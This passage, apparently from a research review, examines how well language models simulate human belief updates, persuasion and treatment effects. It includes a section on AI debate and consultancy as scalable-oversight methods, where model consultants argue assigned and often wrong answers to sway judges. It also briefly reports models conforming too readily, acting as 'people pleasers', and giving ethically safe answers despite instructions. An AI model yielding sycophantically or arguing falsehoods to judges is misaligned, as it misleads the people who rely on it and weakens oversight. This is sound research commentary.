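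This second result is weaker evidence about updating than it may appear, because the model started from ratings it had guessed. If those guesses were wrong, the model could react to the comments exactly as people do and still end with the wrong ratings. Even the no-change rule would fail if it started from the wrong ratings. A fairer test of the reaction alone would compare the model's change with that of real people who started from the rating it guessed.

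*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman et al., 2026) also found that models failed to guess people's prior beliefs. The study replicated a human experiment in which participants rated how far they believed a political statement on a scale from 0 to 4, saw other participants' ratings, and could then revise their own. Proma and colleagues built digital twins of 341 participants from demographic and personality data, and ran 12 openly available models through the same stages.

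Ten of the 12 models gave first ratings that differed significantly from people's. Across individuals, the highest correlation between a model's first ratings and people's was 0.31. To compare the distributions, the researchers measured how far ratings would have to move, on average, to turn one into the other. The models were 0.28 to 1.40 points from the human sample, compared with 0.06 points between two random halves of that sample.

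The direction of the error depended on whether the model reasons before answering. People's first ratings averaged about 2.3, while reasoning models averaged 1.5 and the others 2.6. Two-thirds of the statements were false, and Proma and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may have been better at recognising the false ones. If so, those models were partly reporting what is true instead of what the person believed. The digital twins built by Peng and colleagues had the same fault when they correctly answered questions that their human counterparts got wrong.

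### More frequent, smaller updates

For all six models that Pohl and colleagues tested, the distribution of final ratings differed significantly from the human one, even when the models were given the true first ratings. Most of the models gave too many neutral answers and too few strong ones.

The models also changed their ratings more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. Suppose that three people in ten change their rating by two points and the rest keep theirs, while a model simulating the same ten people changes seven of the ratings by one point. The average change is similar, at 0.6 points for the people and 0.7 for the model. But a study that counted how many people changed their minds would get 30% from the people and 70% from the model, and a study of changes of two points or more would find none in the simulation.

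The models' rankings of the comments were almost unrelated to people's. For every model, the average Kendall's tau between a person's ranking and the matching simulated one was between −0.04 and 0.02, where random ranking would give 0. This is partly because the participants disagreed so much about which comments were convincing that most comments had an average rank near the middle. The paper's main results do not include the correlation between two people's rankings. If that correlation is also close to zero, no model without information about individual taste could have done much better.

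A clearer fault is that each model ranked the same comments high and the same comments low across all the personas. A researcher who asked 391 simulated people which comment was most convincing would therefore see a consensus that did not exist among the real people.

Chen and colleagues looked for features of a reply that influenced people and models differently. Longer replies and replies with links were more likely to persuade both. Replies that introduced words absent from the original post were more likely to change a person's mind, with an odds ratio of 1.15, but less likely to change a model's, with an odds ratio of 0.91. (An odds ratio above 1 means the feature is associated with more success.) Assertive wording was associated with more success among people but made no clear difference to the models.

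Replies that relied only on emotion persuaded people 42% of the time and the models 24% of the time. This was the largest gap for any type of appeal, but only about 60 replies were purely emotional. The findings on novelty and assertiveness come from the full set of replies, though they are associations and don't prove that the wording caused the difference. They still matter to anyone using a model to choose between drafts, because the model may pick the draft that stays closest to what the audience has already said.

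### Demographic and personality details

Pohl and colleagues removed the demographic details, the personality scores or both from the prompts of three models, but kept the first rating and the person's familiarity with the topic. With both removed, the mean difference rose from 0.055 to 0.073 for Qwen and from 0.118 to 0.129 for Llama. For GPT-5-Mini, it went from 0.011 to −0.005, which is slightly closer to zero. Removing only one of the two had no consistent effect either.

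The mean difference is an odd test of a persona, however, because a persona could help a model distinguish between people without changing the average. The human data provide a better argument. Pohl and colleagues looked for characteristics that predicted how much people changed their ratings, and found that the first rating, the topic and familiarity with the topic stood out. Part-time employment was the only demographic or personality variable that did, and one such result among so many variables could easily be chance. If demographics and personality don't predict people's updates, a model can't use them to make better predictions.

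Information about participants' characteristics can make a model's predictions worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen simulated different belief updates for more agreeable people than for less agreeable ones, and GPT-5.2's simulated updates varied with ethnicity and educational qualifications. None of these characteristics made a noticeable difference among the real participants. A researcher comparing groups in the simulated data could therefore mistake differences produced by the personas for real differences in persuadability.

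### Following other people too readily

Pohl and colleagues' participants read comments that other people had written for a different purpose. In many simulations, models instead exchange opinions with one another, as people do in a social network, and the main danger is conformity.

In the experiment by Proma and colleagues, the models changed their ratings more than people did after seeing what others thought. The researchers also correlated each change with the gap between the participant's first rating and the others' average rating. The correlation was 0.32 for people. It was higher for 11 of the 12 models, and the difference was significant for eight of them. The researchers conclude that models conform more than people do.

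The correlation alone is imperfect evidence. The gap and the change are both calculated from the first rating, so someone who happens to give an unusually low first answer will tend to have a large gap and a large upward change, even if nobody influenced them. The models also started from their own guesses, so their gaps were different.

*DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu et al., 2025) avoided the second problem by giving each digital twin the real person's starting opinion. The study put 2,788 Americans into groups of four to discuss one of 107 topics, such as whether euthanasia can be justified. Each person privately rated their agreement from 1 to 6, wrote a short post, chatted with each of the other three in turn, and then privately rated their agreement again. Each twin also received the person's demographic details, reasons for their starting opinion, and first post.

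Discussion brought people's opinions only slightly closer together. The standard deviation of private opinions within a group fell by 0.10 on average. In groups of twins based on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, it fell by 0.34. One participant began by strongly disagreeing that mainstream news organisations do a good job, and still called them very biased in the third round. That participant's Llama twin wrote that it had changed its mind, and finished at the opposite end of the scale.

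The twins began with the right beliefs, so wrong prior beliefs cannot explain this result. Chuang and colleagues found that people tend to move towards the opinion of the person they are talking to, and that the twins did the same but too strongly.

Training Llama on what people had written in other groups helped. Private disagreement then fell by only 0.06, slightly less than it did among humans, and that participant's twin kept its original view. Training also helped two other small models, including on topics missing from the training data. It did not remove all the errors in individual updates, and it required thousands of messages from real discussions.

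Models yield more than people in ordinary conversations too. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people who discussed a question with a chatbot changed their rating by only 0.12 points more than people who read fixed statements, a difference that could be due to chance. The chatbot's answers moved clearly towards the opposite side. Rieger and Roesler, in a 2026 paper cited by Pohl and colleagues, call ChatGPT a "people pleaser" when it takes advice, especially from humans. A habit of giving way would also affect a model playing a particular person, though neither finding covers that case.

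The tendency is not universal. In the study by Chen and colleagues, three of the eight models rejected too many arguments when they played the poster, and all eight did when they predicted the poster's reaction as outside observers. Chen and colleagues suggest that models are persuaded more easily when an argument is addressed to them directly. They did not test this explanation separately, but it would fit the excessive agreement in simulated discussions, where every message is addressed to the model.

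### Drift over repeated rounds

Errors in one update become more serious when the next update starts from the result, a problem Pohl and colleagues call simulation drift. A simulation may begin with real people's opinions, but after the first round it uses the model's version of them. Pohl and colleagues found that models do badly from a false starting point.

A small bias in each round can compound quickly. If every round moved each simulated opinion 10% closer to neutral than it should be, only 59% of the original distance from neutral would remain after five rounds, and 35% after ten. The population would appear to have reached a moderate consensus, and a researcher might credit the intervention being tested.

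Pohl and colleagues tested only one update at a time, so they inferred drift rather than observed it. Chuang and colleagues provide more direct evidence. In one condition, the model predicted each message or rating after seeing what the real participants had written so far. In the other, it saw the real first posts, then only what the simulated participants wrote. Errors were consistently larger in the second condition, even after training. The discussions lasted only three rounds, so they cannot show how the errors would develop over the much longer periods some simulations cover.

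Proma and colleagues limited the problem by treating each round as a separate sample, so that a mistake in one could not affect the next. This is sensible for testing a model, but it means the simulation can't show how opinions develop over many rounds, which is what makes network simulations attractive. It also leaves out a second source of drift, people's choice of whom to listen to. When asked whom they would follow, seven of the nine models that completed this stage chose people whose opinions were, on average, further from their own than was the case for real participants. Over many rounds, such a simulation could expose its population to more disagreement than a real network would.

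### Newer and larger models

Pohl and colleagues conclude that newer and more capable models do not simulate belief updates any better. This is true of their mean differences, where GPT-5-Mini did better than GPT-5.2. But on the typical errors estimated from the same results, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 do slightly better than the smaller models. Part of that advantage could come from staying closer to the first rating.

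The network study's results are similarly mixed, and size seems to help with some parts of the task but not others. In the Qwen3 family, the model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's size) was much further from people's first ratings than the one with 1.7 billion, while the 8 and 32 billion versions were the closest. OpenAI's gpt-oss did slightly worse at 120 billion parameters than at 20 billion. But on conformity, the larger versions of gpt-oss and Gemma 3 were clearly closer to people than the smaller ones.

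In the ChangeMyView study, the newest model, GPT-5.5, was also the most accurate, but it was wrong on 41% of the replies, compared with 46% for the weakest model. Chen and colleagues also found that the models agreed with one another considerably more than with people, so switching models is unlikely to remove much of the error.

One possible cause is post-training, the stage at which developers turn a base model, which only continues text, into a helpful assistant. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) compared three base models with their post-trained versions on an American survey about economics. The base models were consistently better at answering as individual respondents, while the post-trained ones were generally better at estimating the distribution of answers directly. However, that study concerns opinions people already hold. Pohl and colleagues tested belief updates at successive stages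 of post-training in the OLMo 3 family and found that accuracy neither rose nor fell consistently, so there is no good reason yet to expect that using a base model would solve the problem.

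## Debates judged by both people and models

Most tests of simulated belief updates use questions of opinion, which have no correct answer. Experiments on AI debate usually use questions with a known answer, so they can also show whether people and models move towards the correct answer.

### Debate and consultancy

In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. In consultancy, the usual comparison, a single model (the consultant) argues for an assigned answer, and the judge can ask it questions. The assigned answer is correct half the time, and the judge doesn't know when, so a judge who always believed the consultant would be right 50% of the time.

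Both methods can be used to compare human and LLM judges. Researchers can give people and models the same questions, and sometimes the same transcripts, and ask for an answer before and after the debate. The comparison matters because many debate studies have no human judges. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used models as stand-ins for human judges, and *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* also relied on a model's verdicts. Such findings apply to people only if people and models respond alike as judges.

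Equal accuracy does not establish that two judges reach the same verdicts. Two judges who are each right 70% of the time could disagree on as many as 60% of the questions if they never erred on the same one.

### Questions about a hidden story

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) compared human and model judges on questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story and quote from it, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. The judges saw only the question, two possible answers and the arguments, and had little chance of already knowing the answer.

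| Help the judge received | Human judges correct | LLM judge correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

People were more accurate than the models in every condition. The researchers had trained 30 people and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with the other judges and how good their explanations were, so these judges were not typical members of the public.

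In the same table, debate raised accuracy by 28 points over no help for both human and LLM judges, but its advantage over consultancy was 10 points for people and 22 for the LLM. A researcher with only the LLM judge would have estimated debate's benefit over no help correctly but put its advantage over consultancy at more than twice the human figure.

### Personas with mainstream and sceptical beliefs

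The judges in that study had no reason to favour either answer, but *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong views. The researchers selected 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics from 650 Americans. The sceptics believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. The participants judged whether specific claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. They gave an answer and a confidence rating, went through three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, and answered again.

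In the paper's first version, from June 2025, people judged only claims about COVID-19. Only models judged the roughly 180 claims about climate change, so those results can't be compared with human judgments.

| | Mainstream group | Sceptical group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, before → after | 64.2% → 71.1% | 62.0% → 69.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Consultancy, before → after | 63.4% → 55.9% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

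Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. The paper's most prominent figure, a 15.2-point benefit for people with mainstream views, is the difference between their final accuracy in debate and in consultancy. About half of that difference is there because consultancy lowered their accuracy.

The study's design also favoured debate over consultancy. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first. The researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, partly for their thoughtful engagement, so the debate judges were more practised and probably more careful.

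For the model judges, Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o a persona for each participant, with the person's age, gender, education, type of area, politics, and beliefs about vaccines, masks and the origin of COVID-19. They reran each claim with these simulated raters and with GPT-4o without a persona, then counted how often the model and the person gave the same final answer.

| Agreement with people | Mainstream group | Sceptical group | Everyone |
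|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy, no persona | 53.7% | 50.7% | 52.2% |
| Consultancy, persona | 67.4% | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Debate, no persona | 65.5% | 70.4% | 67.9% |
| Debate, persona | 67.2% | 64.8% | 66.1% |

In consultancy, the personas clearly improved GPT-4o's agreement with people, which was barely above chance without them. In debate, they made no difference overall. Agreement with sceptics was 5.6 points lower with a persona, but with 216 sessions that difference could be random variation.

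Rahman and colleagues suggest that debate captures people's varied judgments without any need for a persona. A simpler explanation accounts for much of the agreement: both judges were usually right. GPT-4o without a persona was right 69.8% of the time after debate, and people 70.1%. If they had nothing in common except that tendency, they would still have agreed on

*(0.698 × 0.701) + (0.302 × 0.299) ≈ 58%*

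of the claims. The observed 67.9% is ten points higher, and some of that must reflect claims that were easy or hard for everyone. The two judges had almost identical accuracy, yet gave different answers to about a third of the claims.

With a persona, GPT-4o was right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they did not. This accuracy may be a promising sign for automated supervision, as Rahman and colleagues say, but for simulating people it is an error of about eight points. The same calculation gives an expected agreement of 61% from accuracy alone, only five points below the observed 66.1%. The personas improved the model's performance on the task but did not make it more like the people they described.

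### A before-and-after test with 507 people

For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological developments about which most people have only weak beliefs, including nuclear fusion, mirror-image molecules and planets outside the solar system. They wrote 100 pairs of statements on these topics.

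Each participant first chose between two general statements, for example that people have or have not built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. Their choice placed them in a correct-belief or a false-belief group. They then chose between two specific statements, in this example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it funded research into them and concluded that they were not viable. After a debate or consultancy about the specific statements, they chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played every debater and consultant, with three turns of at most 100 words each.

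The study analysed 507 human decisions, each from a different person. The groups in its results tables add up to 493:

| Between the first and second answer | People | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, with the second question on a related point | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, before a discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
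| Debate, before a discussion with two LLMs | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |

The main result is a statistically significant rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). It probably overstates the benefit, because this group happened to start well below the others, and an unusually low score tends to rise on a second attempt anyway. People in the two discussion conditions also answered again straight after the debate, so their answers measure the same effect. Pooling all three groups (324 people) gives a smaller gain with stronger evidence behind it. Accuracy rose ten points, from 48.5% to 58.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 16 points.

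Consultancy did not help, although 42.5% of participants changed their answer under it, compared with 25% in the main debate group. The changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. One would expect this if people often take advice from a consultant who is wrong half the time.

The evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker. The rise in accuracy after debate was significant and the slight fall after consultancy was not, but that doesn't make the difference between the two methods significant. Final accuracy was 9 points higher after debate than after consultancy, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −6 to 24, which includes zero. The evidence that debate's benefit carries over to related questions is also weak. Accuracy on those questions was 58.4%, with an interval from 49% to 67%, which includes the 50% expected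 from guessing.

### Giving a model a prior belief

Before any debate, the five leading models in the study answered correctly 85% to 93% of the time, so they could not represent people who start with a false belief. Carro and colleagues tried three ways of giving the models a false belief.

In the simplest method, the prompt stated a general belief, true or false, and told the model to answer from that point of view but to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A second method added a persona with demographic details to this prompt.

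The third method, persona capping, changes the model's internal calculations. A language model processes text in layers, and the output of each layer is a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded the activations of three small open models while they played people likely to hold true beliefs, such as an astronomer, or false ones, such as someone afraid of flying. Subtracting the average activations of the ordinary assistant left a direction, *v*, that represented the persona. When the model later judged a debate, the method measured how far its activations pointed in that direction, and raised any value that fell below a threshold, *τ*:

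*new activations = old activations + v × (τ − value along v), if the value is below τ.*

If the threshold is 5 and the value is 2, the method adds 3 times *v*. Values above the threshold stay as they are. The adjustment covered eight consecutive layers.

Carro and colleagues checked each method by counting how often the model's first specific answer matched the general belief they had tried to give it. The two matched 58% of the time with capping alone, 76% with the instruction alone and 79% with all three methods combined. Capping was especially weak at producing false beliefs, as Llama and Qwen still chose the correct answer in about two-thirds of cases. It also damaged knowledge that Gemma was supposed to keep. Gemma's accuracy was 72.3% with no intervention, but 61.5% when the researchers used capping to give it a true belief.

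### A flat average with opposite movements

Claude Sonnet 4 was the main model judge. With an instructed belief, its average accuracy hardly changed after debate or consultancy. The researchers had given it the true belief in half the cases and the false belief in the other half, and the two halves moved in opposite directions:

| Accuracy before → after | Claude, correct belief | Claude, false belief | Claude, average | People, correct belief | People, false belief |
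|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 92.0% → 75.0% | 11.0% → 21.0% | 51.5% → 48.0% | 60.4% → 58.3% | 37.5% → 34.4% |
| Debate | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% | 52.3% → 50.8% | 61.7% → 70.2% | 20.0% → 44.4% |
| Debate, related question | 88.9% → 96.5% | 14.6% → 5.6% | 51.8% → 51.0% | 73.2% → 70.7% | 31.3% → 47.9% |

Consultancy and debate both affected this judge, though the averages don't show it. Consultancy pulled both halves towards 50%, which suggests that Claude often gave way to whoever was arguing. Debate pushed each half further towards the belief in its instructions.

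The changes after consultancy are too large to be chance. Those after the ordinary debate could be chance, and those on related questions are only just significant before correcting for multiple tests. But in each of seven further runs, five of which used only Claude, accuracy again rose in the correct-belief half and fell in the false-belief half.

People with a false belief moved the other way. In the main debate group, 13 of these 45 people switched to the correct answer and 2 switched away from it. This imbalance is significant on its own (p = 0.007), but not after the paper's correction for multiple comparisons. On related questions, Claude and the people moved in opposite directions in both belief groups. Someone who used Claude to predict whether debate corrects misconceptions would have concluded that debate makes them worse.

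### Results from the other models

The effect of debate varied by model. When models were not instructed to hold a belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, a statistically significant gain. Claude's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which was just short of statistical significance. Accuracy changed by three percentage points or less for GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

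With an instructed belief, the four other leading models gave these results:

| Accuracy before → after debate | Correct belief | False belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% | 53.8% → 60.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% | 50.3% → 60.1% |

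The changes in the two halves cancelled out even more clearly for GPT-5.2 than for Claude. One half gained 13 points and the other lost 11, both significant changes, so the average rose by one point. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved in both halves, as people did, but even Gemini's false-belief half finished at 20%, compared with 44% for people.

Debate significantly helped only GPT-5.2 when models had no instructed belief. But GPT-5.2 was also one of the two leading models that debate pushed further into a false belief they were instructed to hold. A model that does well without an instructed belief may therefore not behave well in a persona.

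Debate did not significantly improve the accuracy of any of the three small models. When Gemma was not instructed to hold a belief, its accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after debate. The order of the arguments caused much of the trouble. Llama was right in 83% of debates when the argument for the correct answer came first and in 42% when it came second. Claude showed no significant order effect.

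### Discussion and voting

Many proposals for supervising AI use panels of judges, so Carro and colleagues also tested groups. Discussion did not add to what people had gained from the debate. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% afterwards, while their confidence continued to rise.

The results looked better when the researchers combined people's answers by voting. They sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and took each group's majority answer, which was correct 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident votes raised accuracy after the debate to 65.3%. But the researchers formed these groups afterwards from people who were already in the other analyses, so the result isn't independent evidence that debate works.

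Panels of models behaved differently. When three Claude judges had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion. When consensus was not required, judges in the minority changed their answers 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. This resembles the excessive conformity of the digital twins in simulated group discussions. Larger panels of Claude judges did no better.

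Panels of seven that mixed five models did improve during discussion, from 58.3% to 64.3%. Those judges also had different demographic personas, so the study does not show which kind of variety helped.

### Instructed beliefs and held beliefs

Models' answers fit the belief they were instructed to hold more closely than people's answers fit their real beliefs. Before the debate, people's specific answers matched their general belief 67% of the time, compared with 87% for the instructed models.

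When one person and two LLM judges discussed the same debate, the accuracy gap between the correct-belief and false-belief groups was 27 to 32 points for people and 62 to 66 points for the models, depending on the stage. A person who wrongly thinks that supersonic aircraft never existed may still half-remember Concorde, while a model told to hold that belief tends to apply it consistently.

People were right 74% of the time when they were at least 75% confident after a debate, compared with 61% across all their answers. Claude was more confident when its answer matched its instructions, whether or not the answer was correct. Keeping only confident answers would therefore make the human data more accurate, but it would make the model data less accurate when Claude was instructed to hold a false belief.

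The instruction may partly explain why results varied across models. Models were instructed to keep to a point of view but also to abandon it for good reasons, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a model may treat these as conflicting demands. If so, a change of answer shows how the model balanced the two demands rather than whether it was persuaded, and the results could vary simply because models balanced them differently.

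Asking a model for its own view avoids this problem but creates another, since the model usually knows the answer. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. This would explain why debate helped the LLM judge so much when the story was hidden from it. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) similarly found that the benefit on code and logic tasks depended on whether the model criticising an answer could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could, and on whether the judge used the criticism as a reason to check.

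Researchers who want a model to stand in for uninformed people would therefore do better to use material it has no access to, as Khan and colleagues did, than to tell it to believe something false. Even with such material, their LLM judge exaggerated the advantage of debate over consultancy.

### Gaps in the comparison

Neither of the two studies that measured prior beliefs had a group that answered twice with nothing in between, so the changes they measured could come partly from people thinking about the question again. The consultancy groups partly substitute for such a group, since their accuracy did not rise on a second attempt. But a consultant who is wrong half the time may cancel out a small improvement that people would have made on their own.

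The debates were also short, with at most 600 words each in the 2026 study and 900 in the hidden-story study. Longer debates might give people time to find the weak point in an argument, or might tire them before they do. A model would not tire in the same way, so its agreement with people on short debates may not hold for longer ones.

Most of the model judges are several generations old. Carro and colleagues chose them because a debate judge is supposed to be weaker than the debaters, but the results don't show how the newest models would compare with people. Newer models would probably know more of the answers, so their initial beliefs would be even further from those of an uninformed public. They might also be better at playing someone who is mistaken, and a test of that should score the correct-belief and false-belief groups separately.

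## Predicting the effect of an intervention without participants

Some researchers use a model to forecast the average result of an experiment, such as how much a message will raise support for a policy. This is easier than predicting how each person will respond, because errors about individuals can cancel out in an average. Some of the most impressive results in favour of simulation come from these forecasts.

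### Making and scoring a forecast

One method is to simulate the participants. The researcher writes personas for a sample of people, shows the intervention to some and the control material to the others, and subtracts one group's average answer from the other's. A simpler method is to ask the model how a typical person would respond in each condition. Both give a predicted treatment effect, which researchers can compare with the measured one in several ways:

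- **Direction:** whether the predicted effect is on the same side of zero as the measured one. Some studies also require both to be statistically significant.
- **Size:** how far the predicted effect is from the measured one.
- **Correlation:** whether, across many interventions, larger predicted effects go with larger measured ones.

A model can score well on predicting the direction of effects just by working out what the researchers expected to find. If those expectations were correct in 80% of a set of experiments, the model would also be right 80% of the time. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy on 276 economics experiments that measured behaviour in real-world settings. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the researchers' expectations were correct.

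### High correlations and inflated effects

In the 2024 working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans and had GPT-4 simulate the participants' responses. GPT-4's predictions of 476 treatment effects correlated with the measured effects at 0.85 and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters.

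*Nature* published a revised version in 2026, with Ashokkumar as lead author. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, points out in a commentary that GPT-4 ranked the interventions well but predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. The published version also covers megastudies, which test many interventions in one experiment. The correlations were lower for these studies.

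A lower correlation is to be expected when the interventions have similar effects. If the model's errors are unrelated to the true effects, then

*correlation = s ÷ √(s² + e²),*

where *s* is the standard deviation of the true effects and *e* that of the errors. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 3 points. Across varied experiments whose effects have a standard deviation of 5 points, the correlation is 0.86. Across ten similar messages whose effects have a standard deviation of 1 point, it is only 0.32. A researcher choosing between drafts of one message should therefore not expect a correlation of 0.85.

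Cui, Li and Zhou repeated 156 psychology and management experiments with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (2024), a study later published in *Nature Computational Science*. The models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects and 46% to 63% of the interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. Their effects were two to three times as large as the human ones, measured by Fisher's z, a standard scale. When the original experiment had found no significant effect, the models produced a significant one 68% to 83% of the time.

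These rates make a significant simulated result almost uninformative. Even with the highest rate for real effects and the lowest for null results, a model is only 0.81 ÷ 0.68 ≈ 1.2 times as likely to produce significance when people showed an effect as when they did not. By Bayes' rule, a significant simulated result would then raise the probability of an effect from 50% to about 54%. This calculation slightly understates how informative the simulations are, because reproducing a main effect also required getting its direction right, and some of the original null results may have missed real effects.

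In Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*, study leader Li Ning gives one explanation for the inflated effects. People are distracted and varied, while simulated participants all come from the same model and differ much less within each group. Suppose an intervention raises the average answer on a 7-point scale by 0.1, with 100 participants in each group. If answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, as they might among people, the difference is 0.5 standard errors, which is far from significant. If simulated answers have a standard deviation of 0.3, the same difference is 2.4 standard errors, which is significant.

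Significance also depends on the number of participants, and a researcher can simulate as many as they like. So it is better to report a forecast in the outcome's units, such as points on the scale, and to ignore any p-value calculated from simulated people.

The models did worse on experiments about race, gender and ethics. According to Li Ning, they tended to choose ethically safe answers even when the researchers told them to ignore social norms. Chen, Hu and Lu also found that the results of experiments on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas were hard to predict.

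### Why a good ranking can come with the wrong sizes

Suppose a researcher tests four messages and a model doubles every effect:

| Message | Measured effect (points) | Predicted effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 6 |
| D | 6 | 12 |

The ranking is perfect and the correlation is 1, because doubling every number changes neither. But the predictions are wrong by 3 points on average, the same error as predicting that no message would have any effect. A model that more than doubles every effect therefore predicts effect sizes less accurately than a rule that always predicts zero.

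The error matters if the decision depends on the size of the effect. A campaign that needs a gain of at least 4 points to justify its costs should use only message D, but if it relied on the forecast, it would also accept B and C.

Predicting the size of an effect accurately also matters when planning a human study. The number of participants needed to detect an effect is proportional to 1 ÷ (effect size)², so a researcher who expects twice the real effect will recruit a quarter of the people needed. A study planned to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect would then have only about a 29% chance.

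The concordance coefficient penalises errors of size that correlation ignores:

*concordance = 2 × covariance ÷ (variance of predictions + variance of measured effects + squared difference between their means).*

For the four messages, the concordance is 14 ÷ (14 + 3.5 + 9) ≈ 0.53. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) used a weighted version to score ten recent models on 12 well-known human studies. Each model was tested with four prompts, ranging from no persona to a full backstory. The highest concordance was 0.29, and several scores were close to zero.

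Liu and colleagues separately scored whether the human and simulated data supported the same conclusion about an effect's existence and direction. These scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.59, where 1 means certain agreement on every test. Richer personas did not reliably raise the scores. Adding a backstory raised GPT-5 Nano's score from 0.52 to 0.59 but lowered Gemini 3 Flash's from 0.54 to 0.48.

### Forecasting persuasion

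In *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), the AI company Anthropic measured attitude change in people and then tried to automate the measurement. People and five Claude models wrote arguments of about 250 words for 56 claims on topics such as content moderation and the ethics of space exploration. Each argument's score was the average change in three readers' support for the claim, which they rated from 1 to 7.

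When models rated the arguments instead of people, their scores did not correlate well with the human scores. Anthropic suggested that models may favour their own arguments, agree too readily with whatever they read, or lack the social understanding the task requires. It did not report a correlation coefficient or test these explanations.

Part of the mismatch probably came from noise in the human scores, since each averaged only three people. Suppose individual changes vary around an argument's true effect with a standard deviation of 1 point, and true effects vary across arguments with a standard deviation of 0.2. A model that predicted every true effect exactly would still correlate with the human scores at only about 0.33. Anthropic's result is a good reason not to replace the human raters, but we can't tell from it how badly the models judged the arguments.

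Models seem to be better at predicting broad patterns than whether a particular argument will succeed. In the ChangeMyView study by Chen and colleagues, replies that combined reasoning, emotion and credibility had the highest success rate both with people (57%) and in the models' judgments (66% on average). But even the best model often misjudged individual replies.

*A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection* (2025) used models in a more limited role on arguments from the same forum. A model rated features of each argument, such as how interesting or shareable it was, and a statistical classifier learned from real outcomes how to weigh those ratings. The paper reports that this method helped predict which arguments succeeded. Because the classifier was trained on human outcomes, the result does not support using a model's judgment alone.

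*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) compared predicted and measured attitude change on a much larger scale, using an experiment that tested 11 climate interventions on 59,508 people in 62 countries. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku received each participant's profile and predicted the person's climate beliefs, support for climate policies and environmental action, all scored from 0 to 100.

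| Average error, in points | Three LLMs | Two simple regressions |
|---|---|---|
| Individual answers | 24.3 to 26.1 | 23.0 to 23.7 |
| Treatment effects | 8.7 to 9.4 | 4.3 to 4.4 |

The models predicted individual answers almost as well as the regressions trained on human data, but the models' errors on treatment effects were twice as large. Both results are possible because a treatment effect is a difference between two averages. If a model's answers are 10 points too high in both groups, the errors cancel and the estimated effect is correct. If they are 3 points too low in the control group and 3 points too high in the treated group, each average is closer to the truth, but the estimated effect is 6 points too high.

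This is a problem for researchers preparing a new study, because they can usually check a model only against people who have not received the intervention. Li and Ji tried selecting prompts this way, using 5,093 people from the control group. A prompt that included answers from similar respondents best predicted individuals' answers with all three models, but it made the effect estimates worse in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. Claude's error for the effect on environmental action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A prompt based on a psychological theory of environmental behaviour improved the effect estimates in eight of the nine combinations, but researchers would not have reliably chosen it by checking individual answers.

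Effects on behaviour were the hardest to predict. The correlation between belief and action was 0.11 among people, 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's simulated answers, and 0.75 with the theory-based prompt. A simulated person who became more worried about the climate was therefore too likely to act on it. Li and Ji also rewrote three interventions to argue the opposite. Predicted effects on beliefs and policy support generally fell, as they should, but predicted effects on action changed in no consistent direction.

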